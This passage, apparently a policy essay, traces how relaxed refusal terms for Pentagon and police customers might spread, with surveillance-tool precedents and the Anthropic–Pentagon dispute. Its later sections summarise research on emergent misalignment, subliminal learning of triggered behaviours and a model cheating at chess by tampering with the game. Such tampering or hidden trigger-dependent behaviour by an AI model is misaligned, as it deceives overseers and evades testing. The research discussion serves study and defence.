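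Ross McNutt, who had developed aerial surveillance technology for the Pentagon, founded Persistent Surveillance Systems in Ohio to sell a civilian version. Technical.ly traces that version to Angel Fire. Police in Dayton proposed using it, but city leaders dropped the plan after residents objected. Baltimore police began flights in January 2016 without telling the public. Stanley (2016) points out in *Baltimore Police Secretly Running Aerial Mass-Surveillance Eye in the Sky* that a private donor in Texas paid for the program, so the police never had to ask the city council for money. The flights ended after the press revealed them that August.

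The police tried again in 2020, this time with public meetings and a vote by the city's spending board. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization, funded the contract. The initial request was about $3.7 million. According to the Fourth Circuit's opinion in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the planes photographed about 32 square miles every second and covered around 90 percent of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day. Each person appeared as a single pixel, but analysts could follow the pixels to places where street cameras had clearer pictures.

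The contract limited the program to daylight, low resolution and serious crimes such as murder and armed robbery, although the cameras could have done more. The police had said the company would delete unanalyzed images after 45 days, but an audit found that it kept every image in the first three months and most images after that. The audit attributed this to technical problems and officers' unfamiliarity with the program, which suggests a written limit can fail without anyone intending to break it. Anthropic's contractual limits on Claude Gov have a similar weakness.

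The six-month pilot ended in October 2020 with mixed results. A mayor who opposed the program took office in December, and the city canceled the contract in February 2021. In June 2021, the appeals court ruled eight to seven that looking at the data was a search and that doing so without a warrant violated the Constitution. The court could still decide the case only because the police had kept 14.2 percent of the images. A trial judge and a smaller panel of the same court had sided with the police, so a city outside the court's five states might find judges willing to allow a similar program.

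### Clearview AI and phone-extraction kits

Clearview AI sold its face search service to police and private companies at about the same time. The service looks for a face among more than three billion photos that the company copied from websites and social media. A client list obtained by BuzzFeed News included ICE and the Justice Department, as well as Best Buy, Macy's and a sovereign wealth fund in the United Arab Emirates, although Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said the software was "strictly for law enforcement", according to The Next Web (2020).

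Clearview's logs recorded each client's usage. Techdirt's *Documents Show Clearview Is Selling Facial Recognition Tech To Retailers* (2020) reports more than 6,000 searches by Macy's, a paying customer, and more than 2,000 by Kohl's through 11 accounts. Most private users seem to have had only limited trials. A hosted service can offer trials at almost no cost, and users can accept them without a purchase that a manager or city council would have to approve.

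The ACLU and others sued Clearview in May 2020 under an Illinois law that requires a person's consent before a company collects a scan of their face. The parties settled two years later. According to the ACLU, the settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving most private companies anywhere in the country access to its database. It also bars sales to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years. Clearview said it could still sell companies its matching software without the database (Biometric Update, *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU*, 2022).

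The settlement was easier to carry out than a recall of StingRays, because Clearview ran the service and could close accounts. But it depended on an unusually strict state law on facial data, and there is no obvious equivalent law for a model that refuses too few requests.

The makers of phone-extraction kits, which copy the contents of a seized phone, have less control over their products. In 2019 Forbes reported that used kits from the Israeli company Cellebrite were selling on eBay for as little as $100, though Cellebrite had warned its customers not to resell them.

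### Why the tools spread

A company that develops specialized equipment for the federal government has few customers from whom to recover its costs. The Justice Department and Homeland Security had a combined 434 cell-site simulators in 2016. If development had cost a hypothetical $40 million, Harris would have had to recover about $92,000 per device, and selling the same number to local police would have halved that amount. Harris's actual costs are not public, so cost recovery is only a plausible explanation for its interest in local police.

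Grants and donations helped police buy surveillance equipment that a city might not have paid for itself, and in Baltimore they also let the police avoid a public debate. Stanley sees such funding as a common way for surveillance technology to escape democratic control. In Dayton, residents heard about the plan and stopped it, which supports his argument. The later purchases in California are evidence against it. Anaheim's council approved its new simulator 6–0 with one abstention, and Vallejo's approved its own unanimously without discussing privacy.

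Regular disclosure may limit use more than a single vote does. Oakland and Alameda County share a simulator and must report each year how often they use it. They used it three times in 2017, four times in 2018 and once in 2019. Anaheim, under the same state warrant law, used its device 86 times in 2018 and 196 in 2019, while Baltimore had averaged about 500 uses a year during the period of secrecy. The departments differ in other ways, including how many neighbors they served, so reporting is probably only part of the explanation.

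The Pentagon also gives surplus equipment to local police, including rifles and armored vehicles. None of the tools described here seems to have spread mainly this way, and a hosted model produces no surplus stock to give away.

Federal demand for surveillance technology has grown since then. Techdirt's *ICE Is Going On A Surveillance Shopping Spree* (2026) reports that ICE's 2025 budget was $28.7 billion, nearly triple the previous year's. The agency also wants to give its facial recognition tool to thousands of police officers, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026). ICE would distribute the tool itself, bypassing the usual sales process. Clearview has also kept finding federal customers. Kimery's *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (2026) found that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using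 Clearview months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person cases.

### How well the comparison fits AI models

A hosted permissive model is more like Clearview than a StingRay, because the host can meter each customer's use and close accounts. Someone who holds the model's weights has more freedom than a StingRay's owner, because a police department cannot copy its StingRay for a neighboring town, and new phone networks eventually make old StingRays useless.

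Metering is a limited safeguard. Clearview's logs recorded thousands of searches by department stores while its chief executive was describing the product as a police tool, and the public found out only because someone leaked the records. An AI developer's logs would be similarly limited unless an auditor, a court or a legislature could read them. The developer also earns money from each account it leaves open, so it has a financial reason not to close accounts that are misused.

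Adding a customer is much cheaper for a model than for a device. Anaheim and Vallejo each paid about three-quarters of a million dollars for a cell-site simulator, a price that led smaller towns to go without or borrow. A police department could start using a hosted model with a few accounts and pay only for the requests it makes. If a developer offered local police a permissive version, that version could therefore reach thousands of departments far faster than the StingRay did.

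On the other hand, AI developers may feel less pressure than Harris did to find local buyers for a permissive model. Harris needed law enforcement customers because it could not sell simulators to the public. An AI developer recovers most of a model's cost from its ordinary customers, and tuning the model for a government probably adds little to that cost. The developer may also fear for its reputation if a police department misuses the product.

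Police have reasons to want models that refuse less. A detective might need a model to explain how a drug laboratory works, summarize evidence of child abuse or write messages for an undercover account, and a public model may refuse each of these requests. These uses require lifting fewer restrictions than military uses do. A police department has no use for a model that helps choose bombing targets, but it might want one that can search months of location records.

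It is unclear whether any state or local police force already has a loosened model. Claude Gov and OpenAI's Mission Models were both meant for national security customers. Police might be more likely to get such a model through a contractor than through a direct sale. Palantir, for example, has sold software to both police departments and the military, and it could build a product for detectives that reuses instructions written for soldiers.

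An all-lawful-uses term would also have a different effect in a police contract. Police mostly investigate Americans, so their use of the model would constantly raise questions about Americans' privacy that seldom arise when an analyst reads foreign cables. The term would leave those questions to the law. Courts took about ten years to begin requiring warrants for cell-site simulators, and in the meantime nearly every use that police did not disclose was, in practice, permitted.

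## Other customers asking for the same relaxations

A police department, a foreign ministry or a bank can benefit from the Pentagon's contracts without getting any of the Pentagon's models, because it can ask the developer to relax the same restrictions for it. *Precedent pressure* is the demand for a relaxation on the grounds that another customer already has it.

### How one relaxation leads to the next

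Relaxing a restriction for one customer puts pressure on the developer to do the same for others. The developer has shown that it can loosen the model and still do business, so it can no longer tell the next customer that the restriction is unavoidable. Rivals can then win frustrated customers by offering what the first developer refuses. Finally, the relaxed contract becomes a benchmark, and the next customer can ask for the same wording without arguing for it from the beginning.

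Private buyers already use federal contract terms as a benchmark, though so far on more routine matters than refusals. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) advises companies to copy a federal clause on testing a new model before the old one becomes unavailable. He admits that a private buyer lacks the government's bargaining power.

A customer with several possible suppliers needs only one of them to agree. If four developers each have an 80 percent chance of refusing a demand and decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance of refusing, it is about 6 percent. Real developers watch one another, so they are more likely than these figures suggest to all refuse or all agree.

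Other customers may ask for the same contract terms as a government customer or for the same permissive model. The terms are easier to grant and, on their own, less dangerous, because the developer can simply edit a contract and the customer still uses the ordinary model with its trained refusals intact. Supplying the permissive model takes engineering work and creates another copy or account that can leak.

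### The Pentagon's demand

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to prototype military AI tools. Two of the four had only recently relaxed their rules on such work. According to The Intercept, OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" use until 2024, and Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work in 2025.

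The dispute with Anthropic began that fall, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing all lawful uses, including by contractors and subcontractors. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

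Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. On surveillance, he wrote that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

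Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the term mandatory in January 2026. On February 24 he met Amodei and told him that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" such concerns. OpenAI, Google and xAI had reportedly already agreed to lift their safeguards on unclassified military systems, so Hegseth could treat Anthropic as the exception and use the other companies' agreement to press it to do the same.

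He then said that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a *supply-chain risk* unless it accepted the term by 5:00 p.m. on February 27. Congress created that label to keep saboteurs and spies out of military systems. Alternatively, he said, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The district court later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

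Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed in early March. On the morning Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

The Pentagon's supporters see the two limits as a private company's veto over lawful operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argued in a statement that a company may decline military work, but may not embed itself in military systems and then keep a veto. Michael gave this argument some support when he testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If so, an officer might have had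 to phone the company during an operation. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations apart from its usage policy.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks within hours of the collapse. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Those terms sound like the limits over which Anthropic had just lost its contract.

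Glover (2026) explains in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* that Anthropic wanted to ban both uses whether or not they were legal, while OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and tied its limits to existing law and policy. For example, OpenAI's contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. In September, an OpenAI spokesperson described this limit to The Intercept as a ban on directing autonomous weapons, without mentioning that condition.

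Critics focused on the contract's reliance on law. The government can already buy location records and other personal data about Americans, and officials have often interpreted their surveillance powers broadly. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, said that "every bad intelligence scandal in the last 30 years had a legal memo" approving it. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limits. This reply does less to address the concern that officials will interpret existing laws broadly.

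Critics also doubted OpenAI's cloud-only rule. A source told The Verge that mass surveillance requires the cloud, and that much of the work of finding and tracking a target happens there too. Under the rule, the model couldn't run on a drone, but it could still help decide where to send one.

After a public backlash, Altman went back to the Pentagon, and by March 2 the two sides had agreed on new wording. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* reports that the new wording rules out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially bought data. Altman also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services without a separate change to the contract. These are improvements, but the clause covers only intentional surveillance. It does not seem to cover a model that gathers more than its user intended, which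 Amodei had warned about.

Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, wrote of the deal, "The Department was not asking us to modify how our models behave." By her account, the Pentagon let OpenAI build in whatever refusals it liked and objected only to a company governing operations through a usage policy. The all-lawful-uses term would then change only the contract, not the models. However, OpenAI later acknowledged that the Pentagon had proposed the disputed "minimal refusal rates" wording in a draft, so at some point the Pentagon did want to change the models' behavior too.

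Google and xAI also signed deals for classified work, though much less is known about xAI's terms.

Altman urged the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to Anthropic and every other AI lab. This may have been a sincere attempt to calm the dispute, as he said, but it would also have suited OpenAI, because a developer that has accepted a controversial term has less to fear from critics and stricter rivals if everyone else accepts it too. So suppliers as well as customers can have a reason to make one contract's terms the standard.

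The episode is good evidence that a powerful customer can use one supplier's agreement to pressure another. It is weaker evidence that the pressure works on every supplier, since Anthropic kept its limits and lost the business. The backlash also pushed OpenAI toward stricter terms, so contracts do not always get looser.

### The court cases

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27, 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its views, denied it a fair process and misused the statute. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) noted at the time in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* that her ruling left the other designation standing.

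The appeals court in Washington was much more sympathetic to the Pentagon. It refused in April to suspend the second designation, heard arguments in May, and upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause an operation to fail. Lin had found it undisputed that Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model. The two findings do not quite conflict, because a model could also disrupt an operation by declining a request at the wrong moment, without any action by Anthropic.

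On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split vote helps Anthropic.

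However the rehearing turns out, other developers can lose a contract by refusing an all-lawful-uses term, since even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes. Whether they can be penalized beyond that is still unsettled. Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions of dollars in business, and a developer that sees this happen to a competitor might concede before anyone threatens it. If the full court sides with Anthropic, the penalty for refusing would again be only the lost sale.

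### Whether the term reached civilian agencies

The term nearly spread to the civilian government within a week of the break with Anthropic. On March 6 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, published a draft clause for AI suppliers. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of its supplier's "discretionary policies" and overridden any conflicting commercial terms.

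The draft added that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so GSA was asking for the same terms as the Pentagon and not for its own Claude Gov. A supplier would presumably have had to waive its usage policy and perhaps loosen its outer filters. The draft was less clear about refusals that came from training. These also result from the developer's policy, so the draft, read literally, prohibited them but did not require the supplier to retrain the model to remove them.

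The clause would also have put pressure on developers that had not agreed to it. Baker Botts, a law firm, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to answer for the compliance of the developer whose model it uses, even though it cannot negotiate the developer's standard online terms. Realistically, it could either ask the developer for an exception or switch to a more permissive developer.

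The draft might also have covered local governments. It defined "Government" as any entity allowed to buy through GSA under two sections of federal law, one of which lets states, cities and counties buy information technology from GSA's supply schedules. A county sheriff who bought a chatbot that way could have argued for the same license as a federal agency. GSA probably didn't intend this, but a broad definition can extend a permission to more customers without anyone lobbying for it.

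Industry objected strongly, and GSA withdrew both provisions in a revised draft on June 17. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that the new license is limited to the purposes of the contract and to commercially available features. This would give an agency roughly what a business customer can buy. PSC (2026), a council of government contractors, welcomed the narrower license in its August comments.

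GSA issued the clause around the start of October as a temporary departure from its normal regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. The clause took effect on October 19 and includes further changes that some industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). Those changes favored suppliers, so the clause probably still omits the broad license.

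The June text still puts some pressure on refusals. It required contractors to "ensure" that a model is truthful and does not manipulate its answers in favor of an ideology, whereas the March draft had asked only for commercial efforts. An official could regard a refusal to discuss a sensitive subject as ideological. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that raised objections in August, and that the principles on truthfulness and ideology were one of the subjects. Pullin and her colleagues advise contractors to record when a model declines a government request. These records would help a contractor defend itself, but they would also provide a list of complaints to take to the developer.

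The all-lawful-uses term is still mainly a military one. GSA's retreat shows that suppliers can stop a precedent when they object together and the buyer still wants their products. The Pentagon could approach developers one at a time, while GSA had to publish its draft and invite comments from all of them.

### State and allied governments

No U.S. state or allied government is publicly known to have demanded the Pentagon's terms. Negotiations over classified systems would be secret, so the lack of public reports is weaker evidence about foreign defense ministries than about U.S. states. States have less leverage than the Pentagon because most buy far less and none can threaten a company with the Defense Production Act.

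Allies have mostly wanted the same model. European officials who pressed for Mythos wanted a capability that others had, and nothing in the accounts suggests that they wanted permission for surveillance or autonomous weapons. The closest example of allies getting the same terms is Meta's decision to extend its military exception for Llama to US allies. It is not public whether those governments asked for the exception or Meta offered it.

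The Pentagon's main argument against Anthropic also fits some customers better than others. It was that elected leaders and the officials under them, not companies, should decide how to fight a war. An allied defense ministry can say much the same, and a police chief can make a local version of the argument, but a bank or an oil company cannot.

Developers have good reason to treat an all-lawful-uses term as a weaker safeguard in a private contract than in a government one. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, binds the government but not private businesses, and a company may generally do whatever no law forbids. Under such a term, an employer could use a model to monitor its staff closely, or a campaign consultant could use one to write misleading political messages, wherever those practices are legal.

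### Tiered access for private customers

Private customers can already get a less restricted model through programs in which the developer checks who they are and what they do. The clearest example is Anthropic's Mythos, which is the same model as Fable but without Fable's strong restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. When Anthropic released version 5.2 in November 2026, it invited organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos.

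The number of organizations with Mythos had already grown from about 50 in April to about 200 in June. Federal agencies joined too, despite the president's ban on Anthropic's products. The district court cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it.

OpenAI runs similar programs. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 tuned to refuse fewer requests for legitimate security work, and said it was expanding its program for verified defenders to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The same month it announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, which it offered first to qualified business customers in the United States. Security researchers can qualify as individuals, while access to the biology model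 depends on an organization with its own controls.

These programs relieve some of the pressure to extend one customer's relaxations to others, because they give the developer a principled way to decide who qualifies. A customer has to show a need and a record of responsible work, and cannot just point to someone else's contract. The relaxation is also narrow, so a hospital network that can ask Mythos how an attacker might break into its servers does not gain the right to track its patients with it.

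But publishing criteria encourages organizations to apply, and each new applicant can point to earlier approvals. If one bank has the model, a competing bank can say it faces the same hackers. The developer will find it hard to refuse, particularly when the model is meant to help organizations defend themselves and a refusal would leave the applicant exposed.

The more organizations a developer approves, the more likely its vetting is to miss someone who would misuse the model. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of approved organizations contain such a person. With 50 organizations, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39 percent. With 200, it is about 87 percent. The developer could offset this by vetting more carefully, but it would have to reduce the 1 percent to about a quarter of a percent to bring the risk back to 39 percent.

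### What slows the spread

Liability probably deters developers from relaxing safeguards for private customers more than for the military. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from some lawsuits over defective designs if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers it knew about. A developer could try this defense if a model tuned to the Pentagon's specifications caused harm, though it is uncertain whether a language model would qualify. A developer that had loosened the same model for a chemical company could not use this defense, and the victims' lawyers would ask why it had removed a safeguard that it considered necessary for everyone else.

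Customers can also punish a developer. Glover reports that after OpenAI's Pentagon deal, removals of the ChatGPT app rose by nearly 300 percent, and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States for a while. OpenAI changed its contract within days but kept the deal. The removal figure does not measure how many paying customers left for good. Reputation seems to affect how a developer words a relaxation more than whether it grants one.

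Staff protests likewise did not prevent OpenAI or Google from working on classified networks. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and consumer hardware work, resigned on March 7, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorization had deserved more deliberation. Employees of both companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, against their employers' commercial interest. Protest may have more effect on private deals, because an executive can't tell the staff that national security requires a looser model for an insurance company.

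Vetting a private customer is harder than vetting a government. The Pentagon is a single, well-known customer with its own security staff. A start-up that asks for fewer refusals may be only six months old and could resell its access. The developer has to vet each private customer separately, and the revenue from a small one may not cover the cost.

The main limit on requests for the same relaxations is probably that most customers have no use for what the Pentagon wanted. They want fewer *false refusals*, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had this problem with the commercial Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to make the model usable for public health work, and the court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. An epidemiologist who asks how a virus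 spreads needs the model to recognize that her question is legitimate, which doesn't require a contract permitting every lawful use.

A developer can often fix false refusals for everyone by training the model to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones, so no customer receives an exception that others can cite. This works less well in cybersecurity and biology, where a defender and an attacker may ask the same question and differ only in who they are. Developers have built their access tiers in these fields, where a customer's demand for the same terms is most likely to become a demand for the same model.

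## How government tuning could reach a developer's commercial models

Even if no other customer asks for the Pentagon's terms, behavior that a developer trained into a model for the Pentagon could appear in the chatbot it sells to everyone. This is unlikely to happen by itself, because a developer normally finishes a commercial model, then tunes a copy for the government and leaves the original unchanged. The behavior would reach a commercial model only if someone, deliberately or carelessly, used something from the government project to train it.

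Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts on classified networks, so it cannot train on them. The material most likely to reach a developer's commercial models is probably what its own staff made before they delivered the government variant, such as example conversations, tests and scoring software.

### Reused training data and reward models

A developer can make a model refuse less by fine-tuning it on a dataset of sensitive requests paired with answers that comply. It can also train the model with a *reward model*, a second model whose scores teach the first which answers to give. The dataset and reward model take time to build, and a team preparing the next commercial model might reuse them for the skills they teach, such as reading foreign-language reports. The commercial model could then learn to answer sensitive military requests from anyone. The developer can prevent this by labeling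 each dataset and reward model with the customer it was built for and keeping the government ones out of commercial training.

Labels help less once a model's own answers go back into the training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began mentioning goblins more often. Its use of the word rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward used to train an optional personality called Nerdy. That personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward favored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

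OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The company also found many such mentions in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had the same habit when it was released, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, to suppress the mentions.

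The goblin case is the closest real precedent, though no government was involved. A government variant poses less risk in one respect, because it is usually a separate copy and its behavior could spread only if someone reused its data, rewards or weights. The Nerdy and ordinary personalities ran on the same weights. However, a slightly greater willingness to discuss explosives is harder to notice than talk of goblins, so the developer might take much longer to investigate.

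### Whether a narrow loosening stays narrow

Government examples that got into commercial training might affect a model's answers to more than military questions. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained two small open-weight models to stop refusing requests in one subject. They trained a Mistral model to be less likely to refuse 620 cybersecurity prompts that it had previously refused. Its refusal score on cybersecurity fell from 67 to 6, as intended, but its score on general safety questions also fell, from 94 to 64. A Qwen model's safety score fell much less, from 98 to 91.

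Removing the Mistral model's refusals on safety questions also weakened its refusals on other subjects. Its refusal score fell from 96.5 to 39.5 on questions about bias and from 67 to 10 on cybersecurity. When the researchers added examples of proper refusals in the other subjects, the cybersecurity score recovered fully, but the bias score rose only to 56.5. A commercial model's training presumably includes many proper refusals, so a few stray government examples should do less damage than in this experiment.

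Narrow training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) after fine-tuning models to write code with hidden security flaws. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) that a model trained this way can endorse rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny. If tuning for military work had a similar effect, reusing the tuning data in a commercial model could change that model's general character.

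Ordinary government tuning seems unlikely to cause this broad misbehavior. In one of Betley's control experiments, the model was trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misbehavior did not appear. An officer who openly asks for help with a strike plan is more like that user than like one who unknowingly receives sabotaged code.

Emergent misalignment also differs from a low refusal rate. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect by training a Qwen model on risky financial advice, but its answers to harmful questions stayed largely the same. The model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, whereas a permissive variant answers questions that other models decline. The effect was also brittle. At first, training on about 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove it, and further bad advice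 did not bring it back. When the researchers made the good answers as short as the bad ones, they could misalign the model again.

Where the effect does occur, it is strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared how a model represented 822 test prompts before the harmful training with how badly it answered them afterward. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as code instead of advice, cut misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. The exact figures deserve some caution because, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out, a measured misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cutoff and the choice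 of prompts. But the pattern suggests that a developer worried about government data getting into a commercial model should first test that model on civilian questions about weapons, hacking and surveillance.

### Training a later model on the variant's answers

A developer might use a permissive variant to write training data that its commercial model refuses to produce, such as sample attack code for teaching a model to recognize attacks. A commercial model trained on those answers could learn the variant's permissiveness along with the intended skill. The developer could try to prevent this by removing every answer that the public model should not give, but this filtering is less reliable because of *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait.

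Cloud and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that was not a properly formatted number, fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists, and asked for its favorite animal, which was often the same as the teacher's. Students also picked up misaligned behavior from a misaligned teacher through numbers, code and written reasoning. But a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which suggested that teacher and student had to share a *base model*, from which a developer makes its tuned versions.

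Some of the same researchers later tested more complicated traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent, compared with 95.2 percent for the teacher. In another test, the researchers pushed a teacher to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. A student trained only on that teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, up from 10.9 percent before training.

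A third test is more relevant to government models. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. A student trained on its number lists answered 23.5 percent of prompts with female names in French, and none of those with male names. So a student can partly inherit both a behavior and its trigger. If a variant were permissive only when its instructions described the user as a military planner, a commercial model might inherit that pattern, and ordinary tests would miss it. Nobody has reported testing this with refusals.

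A student model can inherit misalignment even without training on the teacher's text. In one method that Askin and colleagues tested, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher only indicated how likely it would have been to write each word. The student picked up more misalignment this way than when it trained on the teacher's writing. But the misalignment was also easy to reverse, since training with an aligned teacher or on good answers in almost any one subject restored the student's behavior. A developer that finishes every commercial model with its usual safety training would probably remove much of the inherited misalignment.

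The effect has proved fragile in other experiments. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. They found that the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the opening instructions. One Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4 percent of answers with the instructions used in training, but 12.9 percent without them. The untrained model named it in 8.9 percent.

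Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree with part of this. They produced the effect while training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. They also found some transfer between models without a common base, though much less. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97 percent of students had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, the share was 19 percent and the typical increase was 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between larger OLMo and Qwen models.

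Most of these follow-up experiments used models far smaller than a leading commercial one, but Nief and colleagues report that Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In nearly all the results, transfer is much stronger when the teacher and student models share a base. The risk is therefore greatest when a developer updates a commercial model built on the same base as the government variant. A new model that the developer trains from scratch has different starting weights and would probably inherit little through unrelated data. But any model can learn from the variant's answers to requests a commercial model would normally refuse, if those answers are in the training data. The safest course is to use a different teacher, and the next best is to filter the variant's answers and then repeat the refusal training and tests.

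### Merged weights and shared refusal policies

Developers can also combine two models by arithmetic on their weights. If a government variant came from an older commercial model, an engineer could add some of its changes to a newer model from the same base:

new weights = commercial weights + *k* × (government weights − older commercial weights)

With *k* = 0.3, the new model gets 30 percent of each change that the government tuning made. An engineer might do this to make the commercial model better at understanding intelligence documents. But the subtraction does not separate that skill from the looser refusals, so the commercial model could get some of both. The developer can rule this out by keeping the variant's weights off the servers where staff build commercial models, which also protects those weights from theft. No developer is publicly known to have merged a government variant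 into a commercial product.

A refusal policy can also spread more simply, through a shared document. Developers write down which requests a model should decline, then use that document to prepare training examples and grade answers. If the government and commercial teams work from the same document, an exception written for an intelligence agency could change the training of both models. Separate documents prevent this. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, covers the company's "mainline, general-access" models and says that some specialized models do not fully fit it. Claude Gov is presumably one of these, so Anthropic seems to keep the two standards at least partly separate.

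A developer might also deliberately extend the looser policy to everyone, treating government use as a trial. If officials used a model for a year to discuss published military doctrine and nothing went wrong, the developer could reasonably conclude that historians and students should be able to do the same. This reasoning would be weaker for requests that are harmless only when an official makes them.

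### Engineers and the Pentagon contracts

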